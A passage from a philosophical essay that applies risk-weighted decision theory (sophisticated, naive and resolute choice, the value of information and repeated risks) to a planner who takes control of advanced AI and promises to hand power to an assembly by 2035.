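The two sides also disagree about why people dislike unknown odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people distrust such odds in ordinary life, where someone else may be able to rig them, and carry the habit into experiments where nobody can. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that so many subjects in so many countries would do this, and notes that some experiments tried to control for it. In a handover, though, factions that want control of advanced AI would have strong reason to fill the assembly with their own people, so a planner who assumes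 the worst about the assembly's odds out of this habit may be responding sensibly.

The founding team can also influence the odds. If it prevents the assembly from acting before the handover, nobody will know in 2035 whether the assembly is fit to rule, which gives an ambiguity-averse planner a reason to keep power. If the assembly has spent five years making smaller decisions well and in public, the planner may be able to rule out the lowest estimates of its fitness. With the numbers above, the planner would carry out the handover once the lowest chance they took seriously rose from 1/6 to just over 2/9.

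## Naive and sophisticated choice

The planner in the risk-weighted example intends to hand over power but will later prefer to keep it. How much this matters depends on whether the planner decides to take control in the first place, and on whether the planner considers this later change of preference when deciding.

At each node, a naive chooser takes the first step of whichever plan now looks best, without asking whether they will carry out the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will prefer at each later node and picks the best plan among those they would carry out. Both ideas come from Strotz's work on how people spread their spending over time. According to Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Strotz called the second approach consistent planning, and Hammond later renamed it sophisticated choice.

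Hammond's example of a potential addict shows the difference between naive and sophisticated choice. The naive person starts taking the drug, intending to stop in time, but becomes addicted, which is the outcome he initially liked least. The sophisticated person foresees this and never starts, which is his second choice. The planner's problem has the same structure, except that the planner's tastes don't change as the addict's do.

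### Backward induction

To find the sophisticated choice, one works through the decision tree from the end, a method called backward induction.

1. Find the choice nodes that have no further choices after them. At each one, work out which option the person will prefer on getting there, given what they will know by then.
2. Cross out the other options at those nodes.
3. Move back to the choice nodes just before these. List the plans that are still possible, and value each one by the final probabilities of its outcomes, as they look from there.
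4. Keep the best plan at each of these nodes, cross out the others, and carry on back to the start.

Now suppose the planner, who has r(p) = p², can also decline to take control. Declining certainly leads to an outcome worth 48, slightly less than the 50 for shared control, perhaps because the dangers of competition last longer. The rest of the tree is unchanged, with a 0.3 chance that the planner still holds power when the handover is due and has to choose.

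| | Value at the start | Value when the later choice comes |
|---|---|---|
| Never concentrate | 48 | does not arise |
| Concentrate, then hand over | 50 | 50 |
| Concentrate, then keep power if possible | 47.06 | 64 |

The naive planner takes control because the best plan on the list is to concentrate control and later hand it over. If the later choice arises, they value keeping control at 64 and handing it over at 50, so they keep it. At the start, they valued this course at 47.06 and ranked it below never concentrating control.

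The sophisticated planner considers the later choice first, sees that they would keep power, and rules out handing it over. Taking control is then worth 47.06 and declining 48, so they decline.

The result depends on valuing whole plans in the third step. A planner who gave up reduction and replaced the later choice with 64 would still value taking control at 51.26 and would take it. Buchak's sophisticated chooser follows the four steps, as does the planner below.

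### What foresight does for everyone else

Looking ahead stops this planner from taking power they would not give back, but only because declining is worth 48. If declining were worth more than 50, the naive planner would decline too. If it were worth less than 47.06, both planners would take control, and both would keep it if they could. The sophisticated planner never takes control and then hands it over by choice, whatever declining is worth.

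If declining is worth 45, the naive planner who promises a handover is sincere but mistaken, while the sophisticated planner who makes the same promise is lying. Outsiders would see both do the same things. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2023) discusses this problem for economists, who usually see what people do but not the plans they dropped. Economists therefore look for other signs of inconsistency, such as a person giving something up to restrict their own later choices.

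The naive planner's course has an expected utility of 59, so a bystander who accepted the planner's figures and had no special dislike of risk would be glad the planner did not look ahead. But those figures include a 0.8 chance that the planner's own rule goes very well, and bystanders may doubt that. Bystanders who put the chance below about 0.43 would rather the planner had never taken control, even if they maximise expected utility.

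### Briggs's objection

Declining control gives 48 in every state, while taking control and handing it over would give 50 in every state. The sophisticated planner's strategy is therefore dominated. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects to risk-weighted expected utility theory because it can lead people to adopt dominated strategies like this one.

Briggs has two examples that use a smaller version of the Allais prizes, with payoffs given in the lecture slides *Risk* (Briggs 2014). One of 100 numbered tickets will be drawn. A safe bet pays 1,000 whatever the ticket. A risky bet pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and 1,000 on the rest. Rhoda, who has the risk function r(p) = p² and values every unit of money equally, values the safe bet at 1,000 and the risky one at 990.1. If she learns that the ticket is 11 or lower, she values the risky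 bet at about 1,653 and prefers it.

In the first example, Rhoda can take the risky bet with a bonus of 1 unit, or take the safe bet and have the chance to switch if the ticket is 11 or lower. Naive Rhoda takes the safe bet and switches if she can. Whatever the ticket, she ends up with 1 unit less than if she had taken the risky bet with the bonus. Sophisticated Rhoda foresees that she would switch, so she takes the risky bet with the bonus.

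The second example makes Rhoda's sophisticated choice look worse. Before she chooses a bet, someone offers to tell her whether the ticket is 11 or lower, and to pay her 1 unit for listening. If she accepts and the ticket is 11 or lower, she will pick the risky bet. Accepting is therefore worth 991.1 to her at the start, so she refuses and keeps the safe bet, which is worth 1,000. If she had accepted and still chosen the safe bet, she would have had 1,001 whatever the ticket's number. She would accept the offer only if the payment exceeded 9.9 units.

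The planner who declines control is in the same position as Rhoda when she refuses to listen. Both could take the first step of the better strategy, but they reject it because they expect to make what they now consider the wrong choice at the second step. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because they will still want to take the second step when they reach it.

Buchak agrees that naive Rhoda is irrational, and that it is irrational for anyone to choose a strategy when another available strategy does better in every state. But she denies that the better strategy was available to sophisticated Rhoda. Someone who pays full price for a baseball ticket does worse, wherever they sit, than someone with a discount coupon, but they have made no mistake if they had no coupon.

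On Buchak's account, a person's options are the things they can choose at a particular time. Before she hears about the ticket, Rhoda can choose to listen, but she cannot also choose the safe bet for her later self. After she hears that the ticket is low, she can choose the safe bet but won't want to. She can never choose both steps together. Briggs replies that a strategy can be open to Rhoda even if she can never choose all of it at once, because she can take each step when it comes.

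### One planner or two

This dispute depends on what we take an agent to be. On what Buchak calls the time-slice view, a person is a series of selves, each existing at one time and acting on its own preferences. My present self can influence later ones only as it can influence other people, by rewarding or penalising them, removing some of their options, or getting them to care about what it wants. It cannot make their choices. Someone who sees themselves this way has good reason to treat their later choices as facts to plan around.

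On the whole-person view, the agent is the person who lasts through all these times and can adopt a course of action as a whole. Sophisticated choice then looks odd, like a man refusing to look after a friend's savings because he predicts he would spend them. He may well be right, but the friend could fairly answer that the man could just leave the money alone.

Buchak treats Rhoda's problem as a game between two people, one who chooses before the news and one who chooses after it, to see what the time-slice view implies. The handover can be modelled the same way. In each cell, the first number is the value to the planner at the start, and the second is the value to the planner who faces the later choice, if it arises.

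| | Later self would hand over | Later self would keep power |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes control | 50, 50 | 47.06, 64 |
| Earlier self declines | 48, 48 | 48, 48 |

The later self would keep power, because keeping it gives that self 64 and handing it over gives 50. The earlier self knows this and declines, because declining gives it 48 and accepting would give it 47.06. Game theorists call this outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player would do the best they can at every point in the game, including points they never reach. Both selves would still have preferred the handover, which would have given them 50 each.

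Two separate people can easily end up in this position. Most game theorists think this is unfortunate but that neither person is irrational, because each did the best they could given what the other would do. Buchak argues that anyone who sees a person as a series of selves should say the same about Rhoda. Neither of her selves has a choice that would be better whatever the other does. For the planner, taking control is better than declining if the later self would hand it over, but worse if the later self would not.

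A minority of theorists think that two people are irrational if they settle for an outcome they both like less. But these theorists typically also think that the two can agree on the better pair of choices and each do their part. If successive selves can do this too, Rhoda can choose resolutely and get the 1,001, and Briggs's objection no longer applies to her.

### What each side must accept

Three claims cannot all be true: that it can be rational to maximise risk-weighted expected utility, that rational people choose in the sophisticated way, and that it is irrational to follow a dominated strategy over time.

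Someone who uses Briggs's argument against risk-weighted expected utility keeps the last two claims and gives up the first. They then have to explain how we can blame Rhoda for not choosing differently later if that choice is fixed enough that she should plan around it. Buchak thinks these two ideas are hard to reconcile, and that a critic who wants both has to describe an agent for whom they make sense.

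A defender of the theory has to give up one of the other two claims. Giving up the third means accepting that a person can do worse in every state than they could have done by acting differently at each step, without ever having been irrational. Rationality then applies to each of the person's successive selves but not to their life as a whole. Giving up the second means defending resolute choice and explaining why a later self should carry out a plan it would rather drop. Buchak does not decide between the two views of agency, but suggests that resolute choice may be the better option if a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack.

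Buchak's reply seems enough to clear the sophisticated planner of irrationality, at least on the time-slice view. But if the planner of 2030 and the planner of 2035 are like two people, as on that view, a promise in 2030 to share power is only a statement about what somebody else will do. Sutskever and Brockman treated Musk's assurances rather like this when they set aside his current intentions and asked what he might choose once the company was close to AGI. On the whole-person view, the planner really can promise, but later preferring to keep power is no excuse for breaking that promise.

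In deciding whether to take control, how likely the planner is to follow the better strategy may matter more than whether that strategy counts as available. A planner who is unsure could treat their own later choice as a chance event. With the numbers above, taking control is then worth more than 48 only if they think the probability that they would hand it over is above about 57%. Briggs and Buchak could agree on that figure without settling what an option is.

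### An option worth less than nothing

Without the option to keep power, taking control would be worth 50 to the planner instead of 47.06, and they would take control. The option therefore has a value of −2.94 at the start. Its value is negative because the planner expects to use it, though at the start they would prefer not to. If they could be sure of ignoring the option, its value could not be negative.

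For an expected-utility maximiser, the same option is worth +9, since taking control is worth 59 with it and 50 without it. More generally, a free extra option can't make things worse for a person whose later choices will agree with their present ranking of plans, because they will use it only where they now want to use it.

The harm depends on how likely the later choice is to arise. The planner's other figures are unchanged in the following table.

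| Chance that the choice arises | Value of taking control with the option | Value without it | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.34 | 50 | −1.66 |
| 0.3 | 47.06 | 50 | −2.94 |
| 0.5 | 48.50 | 50 | −1.50 |
| 0.7 | 52.66 | 50 | +2.66 |

The main example, which puts the probability of the choice at 0.3, is close to the worst case. If the probability is much lower, the planner will rarely get to misuse the option. If it is much higher, the planner wants to keep power from the start and so sees the option as an advantage.

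If declining control is worth 48, the sophisticated planner declines only when the chance is between about 0.13 and 0.46. At 0.1 and 0.5, they would still prefer to have the option removed, but if nobody can remove it, they take control anyway, knowing they will keep power if they can. So even a planner who looks ahead and wishes they could be trusted may take control without being trustworthy.

The value of the option to keep power also changes over time. In 2030, the planner would welcome its removal and might even give something up to be rid of it. By 2035, when they can use the option, keeping power is worth 64 to them and handing it over is worth 50. The option is then worth 14, and they would fight to keep it.

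### Free information

Learning something before making a decision usually helps. The mountaineer's best plan is worth 7.6 if she can see the weather before deciding whether to climb, but only 6 if she has to decide the night before.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. According to Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had already published the central result in 1931, and Frank Ramsey's unpublished notes contain it too. Write P(e) for the probability of learning e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of option a after learning it. The theorem says that

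the sum over e of P(e) × [the highest EU(a | e) of any a] ≥ the highest value, for any a, of [the sum over e of P(e) × EU(a | e)].

The left side is the value of learning first and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Whatever the news, the option the person then picks is at least as good, given that news, as the one that looked best beforehand. The same holds on average, so free information never lowers expected utility, and it raises expected utility whenever it might lead the person to a better choice.

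The averaging step fails for someone who maximises risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose our planner has taken control and can either commit to the handover now or wait to learn whether control becomes shared anyway. If it does, the two plans are equally good, at 50. If it doesn't, keeping power is better, by 64 to 50. So keeping power is at least as good as handing it over whatever the planner learns, but before they learn it, keeping power is worse, by 47.06 to 50. Because the planner would keep power if they waited and still could, they commit now, and would give up as much as 2.94 units to avoid waiting.

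Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that anyone who violates independence will sometimes turn down free information in this way. Suppose a person prefers Y to X, but prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether she will get Z. If she accepts and learns that she won't get Z, she will pick Y. Accepting therefore amounts to choosing the lottery with Y, so she refuses in order to choose the lottery with X.

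Wakker's argument assumes that the information is free and doesn't change what the person wants. He sets aside ordinary reasons for not wanting to know something, such as a wish to avoid responsibility or a fear of bad news, which he would include in the description of the problem. He also assumes that the person can foresee her later choice and has no way to commit to a different one, but not that she agrees with it in advance. A resolute chooser could commit to a different choice, so she would have no need to refuse the information.

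Wakker counts the result as an argument for independence, since he thinks that under a good theory of choice, people should always welcome free information. But he admits that his reasoning may seem circular, because he would explain each apparent exception by saying that the information had changed something else. Bradley and Steele (2015) show that Good's theorem fails for people with imprecise probabilities, as it did for the ambiguity-averse planner who refused to wait.

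Buchak defends some refusals of information in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). True information can still mislead a person into an act that turns out worse than what they would have done without it. When Rhoda learns that the ticket is 11 or lower, she switches to the risky bet, and if the ticket is number 1, she has lost 1,000 by listening. For an expected-utility maximiser, the chance of a better choice always makes up for this risk, but it may not for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

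The news that control has not reverted misleads the planner if they go on to rule badly and helps them if their rule brings a near-best future. The helpful case is four times as likely, but at the start the planner gives about twice as much weight to the misleading case.

Buchak also suggested that refusing evidence might be a sensible way to pursue one's goals and still be a fault in someone who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that her theory doesn't allow this separation. Evidence usually brings a person's beliefs closer to the truth, but sometimes takes them further away. They see no reason why giving extra weight to bad outcomes should be rational when pursuing money or safety but irrational when pursuing accuracy. So a risk-averse person can be right to avoid some free evidence even when their only aim is accuracy.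 They leave open whether we should accept this or conclude that this kind of risk aversion is irrational.

This casts doubt on the hope that a careful ruler would also be inquisitive. *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* raises a related doubt about programmes that inform people about inequalities between social groups. Such programmes assume that people will take in accurate information when offered it. Good's theorem appears to make doing so rational, but it may not apply to risk-averse members of an advantaged group.

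Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* shows that perfect information never harms someone who satisfies a weak dominance condition, even if they violate independence, so only incomplete information can harm them. A person who learns exactly which state is actual can pick the best option in that state, and so does at least as well in every state as if they had chosen without knowing the state.

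### Keeping options open while we learn

People who want a group to take control and end the danger from AI also want it to put off lasting decisions until everyone has had time to think. A natural argument for this plan is that temporary control keeps options open, and those who decide later will know more than anyone does now.

Good's theorem seems to support the argument. If the planner maximises expected utility, control itself does not reduce utility, and the world can still be shared out later, then waiting to decide cannot lower their expected utility. In the main example, leaving the later choice open adds 9 units for this planner, but all of that gain comes from the cases in which they keep power. The argument therefore gives them a reason to take control and wait, but no reason to expect that they will later hand it over.

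For the risk-averse planner, the argument can fail completely, because temporary control also leaves open the option to keep power. Whether they should want that option depends on how much they will learn before choosing. If they learn only that control has not reverted, the option lowers the value of taking control to 47.06. If they also learn exactly how their own rule would turn out, they will keep power only when it leads to a near-best future. Taking control is then worth 50 + r(0.24) × 50, or 52.88, more than if they had been bound to hand over power.

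In an intermediate case, a test detects some of the cases in which the planner's rule would go badly, and never gives a false alarm. If it catches at least 17% of the bad cases, taking control with the option open is worth more than 48, so the sophisticated planner takes it. But the planner would still rather be bound to hand over unless the test catches more than about 51% of them. A planner who appeals to what we will learn should therefore be able to say what the test is and how often it would miss a bad ruler. Four quiet years in charge might be a weak test, since a ruler who will do terrible things later may have had no reason to do them yet.

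The argument also assumes that the people in power will respond well to new evidence. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's theorem requires a person to be certain that they will update their beliefs by the standard rule. An expected-utility maximiser who lacks this certainty can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. A planner might reasonably fear that years of power and flattery would make them read every ambiguous finding as evidence that they should stay in power. They could then do better by deciding on the handover in advance, even though they will know more later.

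Whose options stay open also matters, because temporary control gives the holder more choices and everyone else fewer. If the holder keeps power, other people may never get their choices back. But a plan can benefit from learning without leaving every option open. Suppose the planner must share power in 2035 but may choose between two forms of shared control. The first is worth 50. The second will turn out to be worth either 60 or 40, and the planner will know which by then. They will choose the second only if it is worth 60, so they get at least 50 either way. Having this choice can't lower the value of taking control, whatever the planner's attitude to risk, and nobody has to trust the planner to decide whether to share power.

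## Resolute choice

When declining control is worth 48, the naive planner takes control and keeps it if they can, and the sophisticated planner declines. A resolute planner takes control and hands it over, which is the plan both of the others preferred at the start. At that point the plan is worth 50, compared with 48 for declining and 47.06 for keeping power where possible. If control doesn't become shared anyway, the resolute planner hands it over even though they would by then value keeping it at 64. The outcome is worth 50 in either case.

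The resolute planner therefore gets 50 in every state and gives the people waiting for a handover what they were promised. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing this way is rational and whether people can do it.

### McClennen's proposal

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out resolute choice in a 1990 book. Lotito explains it with an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a person prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Like the Allais choices, these preferences violate independence.

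The person can now enter a lottery or take a fixed alternative. The lottery has a 34% chance of leading to a choice between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise pays nothing. The fixed alternative pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise. A naive person enters the lottery meaning to gamble, takes the $2,400 if the choice comes, and either way ends up with $1 less than the fixed alternative would have paid. A sophisticated person takes the fixed alternative. A resolute person enters the lottery and gambles as planned, which gives them the 33% chance of $2,500 they wanted most.

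McClennen compared what a person finds acceptable at a later node of a decision tree with their original plan and with a fresh view, which is what they would choose if the tree began at that node. Dynamic consistency requires their judgement at the node to match the original plan, and separability requires it to match the fresh view. At the 2035 node, the planner's original plan is to hand over power and the fresh view is to keep it, so they can't satisfy both conditions. The resolute planner follows the original plan and gives up separability.

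They keep reduction, which McClennen divided into two parts. Under the first, the value of a plan that takes only one choice, made at the start, depends only on its outcomes and their probabilities. Under the second, a plan that takes several choices is worth as much as it would be if a machine carried out every step after a single decision. The sophisticated planner rejects the second part. This planner would value the handover at 50 and choose it if there were such a machine, but rules it out without one because they expect to choose differently in 2035.

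A resolute planner follows whatever plan looked best at the start, and that plan may not include a handover. In the opposite reversal, where r(p) = p/(2 − p), the planner takes control intending to keep it and later prefers to give it up. A resolute planner then keeps power that a naive planner would have shared.

### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina reached the same choices by a different argument. He argued that a risk someone has run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and can still matter to what they choose next. In Lotito's account of this method, a person at a later node applies the formula to the whole original gamble, including the branches that can no longer happen. In 2035 the planner still counts the 0.7 chance that control would have become shared anyway, so handing over is worth 50 and keeping power 47.06.

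Machina also gives up separability. Lotito treats Machina's proposal as substantially equivalent to McClennen's, and the two lead to the same actions. But on Machina's account, the holder of power prefers to hand it over, and so has no temptation to overcome.

Counting risks that are over needs some justification. What people ate for lunch can affect what they want for dinner because lunch leaves them full, but it is harder to say what lasting effect a chance has if it came to nothing. In the fairness example, Gita had a real chance of getting the good, and respecting the coin toss respects that chance. A planner who cares only about how humanity fares has no similar reason, because by 2035 the chance that control would revert is gone, and counting it does nothing for anyone's future.

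The method also relies on the holder's memory of the odds. If the holder decides in 2035 that the later choice had a 0.6 chance of arising rather than 0.3, the plan to keep power scores 50.24, which is higher than the handover. A written record of the odds from 2030 would make such a revision harder.

### Gauthier's version

The philosopher David Gauthier, who worked on why it can be rational to keep agreements, defended a more limited kind of resolve. He argued that a person should continue with a plan as long as they can expect to do better by continuing than if they had never adopted it, even if they think another option would now be better.

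Without the plan, the planner would have declined control and got 48. Handing over gives 50, so they should hand over, even though keeping power is worth 64. Gauthier gives up separability too, because the value of declining control still affects the choice in 2035, when it is too late to decline.

| | What the holder compares at the later choice | Handing over | The alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
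| McClennen | The plans as they looked at the start | 50 | 47.06 |
| Machina | Both options, still counting the 0.7 chance | 50 | 47.06 |
| Gauthier | Continuing the plan and never having adopted it | 50 | 48 |
| Separability | Only what can still happen | 50 | 64 |

Gauthier's rule works best when the planner needed other people's consent to take control. If nobody could have stopped them, they might have taken power without any plan to share it, and would now be free to keep it. They would then be comparing 50 with 64, and the rule would give them no reason to hand over control.

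### Acting against a preference

It is hard to see why someone who now prefers to keep power should give it up because of how they ranked their plans five years earlier. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma names Isaac Levi, Patrick Maher and Katie Steele among those who doubt that it can be rational to follow an earlier plan against one's current preferences. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz have raised similar doubts.

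Defenders of resolute choice point to its results. The sophisticated planner would give up as much as 2 units for a way to force themselves to hand over control, while the resolute planner gets the same result without giving up anything. This is a good reason to want to be resolute in 2030, but a weaker reason to hand over control in 2035, when the planner already has whatever benefit the concentration brought and would lose an option worth 64.

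Thoma gives a different answer, based on Buchak's interpretation of her own theory. The utility function expresses what a person ultimately wants, and the risk function only describes how they pursue it. Someone who acts against a preference between two gambles may therefore not be acting against any of their goals. The planner wants humanity to fare well in 2030 and in 2035, and the figures of 50 and 64 also reflect how the planner weighs the chances. This seems a fair defence of a planner who hands over power, but it applies equally to one who keeps it, because that planner has the same goals. It shows at most that resolve is permissible, and the people waiting for a handover need the planner to go through with it.

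Critics also suspect that resolve is only a new preference. Suppose the holder counts breaking the promise as a loss of 15 units, whatever happens afterwards. Keeping power is then worth 49, so they prefer to hand it over. They don't need resolve, and they satisfy separability once the description of the outcomes includes the broken promise. A sophisticated planner who knew this about themselves would take control and later hand it over. So the resolute planner seems either to have a preference of this kind, in which case McClennen has added nothing to the theory of choice, or to act against their preferences for no clear reason.

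One way out is that adopting a plan can change what a person prefers at the later node. Under Rabinowicz's proposal, which he calls wise choice, a planner may adopt a plan that goes against the fresh view, but only if they predict that their preferences will adjust to it. He gives up separability, because the adjusted preferences depend on the plan, and the part of reduction that treats a plan in several steps like a single choice. This version seems the most useful for a handover, because the planner has to ask, before they take control, whether their resolve will last.

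Hammond's potential addict shows how much resolve can demand. A resolute person would start taking the drug, enjoy it while it was harmless, and then stop. Most of us would advise them not to start. The planner's case is less extreme because holding power doesn't change their tastes in the example, though it might in reality. Thoma notes that people often manage to act on their longer-term preferences, for instance by leaving savings in a risky investment they could sell at any time. But an investor who does this risks only their own money and can expect to end up richer, while a holder of power has to give that power up for good.

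### Calculating a plan that later selves will keep

Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, tried to make resolute choice computable. Comparing every strategy at the start takes too long in even a moderately large decision tree, and it assumes that the person will later follow the strategy they chose. Jaffray instead treats the person as a series of selves who cooperate to some extent. He argues that they have reason to cooperate because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. The second reason is doubtful for a planner, who in 2030 may be quite wrong about what they will want in 2035.

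The selves' common aim is an undominated strategy, meaning that no other available strategy is at least as good in every state and better in some. In the least demanding form of cooperation, each self promises only to avoid steps that aren't part of any undominated strategy. The person removes those steps from the decision tree and then works backwards as a sophisticated chooser would. This protects the person from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. But the selves may still end up with a dominated strategy by combining steps from several undominated ones.

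This rule has an unwelcome result for the handover. It eliminates declining, because handing over is better in every state, but it doesn't eliminate keeping power, which sometimes leads to a near-best future and so isn't dominated. The later self then keeps power, and the earlier self can no longer prevent this by declining. The planner takes control and keeps it if they can, which they value at 47.06 at the start. Without any cooperation, they would have declined.

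Jaffray's fuller procedure starts by assigning a positive probability to every event and finding the strategy with the highest average payoff, which one can do by working backwards. Repeating this with other probabilities gives a list of undominated strategies. Each self, starting with the last, then picks from this list by its own cautious standard. Jaffray also limits how much each self will give up compared with the best it knows it could get. If every strategy on the list would require some self to give up more than its limit, cooperation fails.

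The limit roughly measures how much resolve a handover needs. In the main example, the self of 2035 must accept a loss of 14 units, from 64 to 50. If the planner put the chance of ruling well at 0.75 instead of 0.8, keeping power would be worth 56.25 at the later choice and the loss would be only 6.25. A planner who doubts their own resolve could look for a version of the plan with a smaller loss, for example by making shared control more attractive. But even perfect cooperation between the selves needn't produce a handover, because keeping power is undominated too. Jaffray leaves open whether his procedures strike a good compromise between them.

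### When to depart from the plan

Even a resolute planner should abandon a plan in some circumstances. Suppose the planner discovers in 2034 that a faction has bribed many members of the assembly, which nobody had anticipated, and a handover is now worth only 47. Keeping power is still worth 64, but it was already worth more than a handover before the discovery, so the planner's wish to keep power doesn't show that the bribery justifies keeping it.

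A better test is what the planner would have decided in 2030 if they had known about the bribery. Planning to hand over would have offered a 0.7 chance of 50 and a 0.3 chance of 47, worth 47 + r(0.7) × 3, or 48.47. That is still more than declining (48) or keeping power (47.06). Although the bribery was unforeseen, knowing about it wouldn't have changed the plan, so a resolute planner hands over. If the bribery had lowered the handover's value to 42, planning for it would have been worth 45.92, and the planner would have a good reason to keep power, at least until someone repaired the assembly.

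The break-even value is about 44 if the planner would have expected the bribery whenever the later choice arose, and about 40 if they would have thought it very unlikely. The two figures differ because, in Buchak's theory, the value of one part of a plan depends on the rest. The result of the test therefore depends on how likely the discovery would have seemed. Under Gauthier's rule, the planner is no longer bound by the plan once the handover is worth less than 48, so the bribery would be enough to release them.

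News that the plan already covered is not a reason to depart from it. The planner knew in 2030 that control might not revert and that they would then want to keep it. If they wrote down their values and probabilities that year, other people can check whether a later discovery would have changed the plan.

### Many risks taken together

A holder with no new facts to cite might still claim in 2035 that the plan rested on poor reasoning. Thoma's argument about repeated risks could support that claim, even for a perfectly resolute planner.

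The argument starts with a coin toss that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, who would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. A risk-averse person with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally would make the same choices. One bet is worth −100 + r(0.5) × 300, or −$25. Three together are already worth taking, and a hundred are worth $4,004.56, not far below their average payoff of $5,000. Over a hundred bets, the wins and losses largely offset each other, and the chance of losing money overall is below 0.5%.

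Now suppose the colleague gets the offers one at a time, on a hundred consecutive days. If he is sophisticated, he knows he will refuse the last bet, so he treats the one before it as if it were the last and refuses them all. He would pay up to $4,004.56 to bind himself to accept them. If he is resolute, he compares the plans at the start and accepts every bet.

Everyone makes many risky choices over a lifetime, about travel, food, savings and much else. Buchak's theory applies one risk function to a person's overall utility, so risks of different kinds can offset one another. Many decision theorists hold that we may consider a choice on its own only if we would reach the same decision after considering everything relevant. For a resolute person, the relevant considerations include all the other risks they expect to take. Thoma therefore concludes that a resolute person who follows Buchak's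 theory will treat small risks almost as an expected-utility maximiser does, and will rarely show the caution that the theory was meant to defend.

If defenders of the theory let people decide how many choices to consider together, or let them be resolute only some of the time, someone with a given risk function could accept all, some or none of the bets, so the function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk. Someone holding power could then justify either keeping it or sharing it by choosing how many other risks to count.

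The argument is a problem for the handover because keeping power has the higher expected utility in the main example, and the planner intends to hand over power only because they are cautious. If being resolute requires them to consider all their risks together, and doing so removes their caution, they will resolve to keep power.

Stefánsson shows in *Longtermism and social risk-taking* that other risks can have this effect even if the planner doesn't choose them. In his example, a planner with r(p) = p² rejects a 50/50 gamble between losing 1 unit of wellbeing and gaining 2 when it stands alone. The planner accepts the same gamble if the future is already very uncertain but likely to be good, because adding the gamble raises the future's value from 62.03 to 62.27.

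The same thing can happen to the handover. Suppose that after 2035 an independent coin toss will decide whether humanity gains another 100 units, whoever controls AI. The plan to hand over is then worth 50 + r(0.5) × 100 = 75, and the plan to keep power is worth 78.03. The planner therefore intends from the start to keep power, and would do so for any such toss with a prize above about 26 units. The reversal in the main example thus depends on humanity facing no other independent risk of this size, or on the planner ignoring it. The same holds for naive and sophisticated planners, since the toss isn't one of their choices.

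### Very high stakes

This argument is weaker for a takeover, because the stakes are much higher than in the other choices a planner will make, and because keeping power risks a disaster that could also destroy other gains.

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves part of what Thoma had conjectured. Suppose two options differ in expected value, and a long enough series of other independent risks follows whichever one is chosen. Anyone with a continuous risk function will then prefer the option with the higher expected value, provided that the other risks stay above some minimum size and each has a limited spread. How long the series must be depends on the stakes and on how cautious the person is. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. With r(p) = p², a person who faces this choice at least 11 times prefers the gamble.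 With r(p) = p⁴ they must face it 55 times, and with r(p) = p⁵ well over 1,000 times.

No matter how many ordinary choices follow, the planner will still be cautious about a decision if its stakes are high enough. Wilkinson gives the example of a political leader deciding to start a war, and taking control of advanced AI is surely another. Suppose the planner will also take 10,000 independent risks, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01 units for humanity. Together these have a standard deviation of only 1 unit, and the planner still intends to hand over control. Thoma's conclusion is mainly about small stakes, and Wilkinson replies that a theory that departs from expected value only in the most important decisions is still a real alternative to it.

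That leaves humanity's other large risks. Stefánsson's argument for taking risks together requires them to be fairly independent. Lifting pandemic restrictions in preschools and lifting them in high schools would probably go well or badly together, so someone cautious about one has little reason to be bolder about both. The argument also requires that people can stop a policy that turns out badly. Sweden opened its state-funded schools to private providers in the 1990s, and most experts now seem to think the results have been harmful, but the companies that profit from the system have lobbied to keep it. The argument also doesn't cover gambles that could end in catastrophe, because losing one can prevent people from enjoying the gains from the others.

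A takeover could fail on all these points. The person with the strongest interest in keeping the new arrangement would also control the most powerful technology, and by definition, nobody can stop lasting bad rule. A terrible ruler would probably waste humanity's other opportunities too. If bad rule forfeits the 100 units that the coin toss might bring, the value of the plan to keep power falls to 73.35, and the planner again intends to hand over power.

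| Humanity's other risks | Start: hand over | Start: keep power | Later choice: hand over | Later choice: keep power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 47.06 | 50 | 64 |
| 10,000 very small ones | 49.44 | 46.75 | 49.44 | 63.62 |
| An independent toss for 100 more | 75 | 78.03 | 75 | 97 |
| The same toss, but bad rule forfeits the gain | 75 | 73.35 | 75 | 80 |

These figures assume that the other risks are still unsettled at the later choice. In the last row, the planner intends to hand over but later prefers to keep power, so the handover again depends on resolve. If bad rule would not always forfeit the gain, the planner intends to hand over as long as the chance that it would is above about 64%. Nobody can measure this chance well, but people deciding whether to trust a planner can at least ask what the planner thinks would happen to everything else under a bad ruler.

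Stefánsson adds that taking a longer view can make a planner more cautious about catastrophe. Someone who expects only two more favourable gambles might accept an even chance of extinction for a small gain, while someone who expects a hundred would refuse because they have much more to lose. A planner who thinks humanity has a long and promising future under shared control has a similar reason not to risk lasting bad rule.

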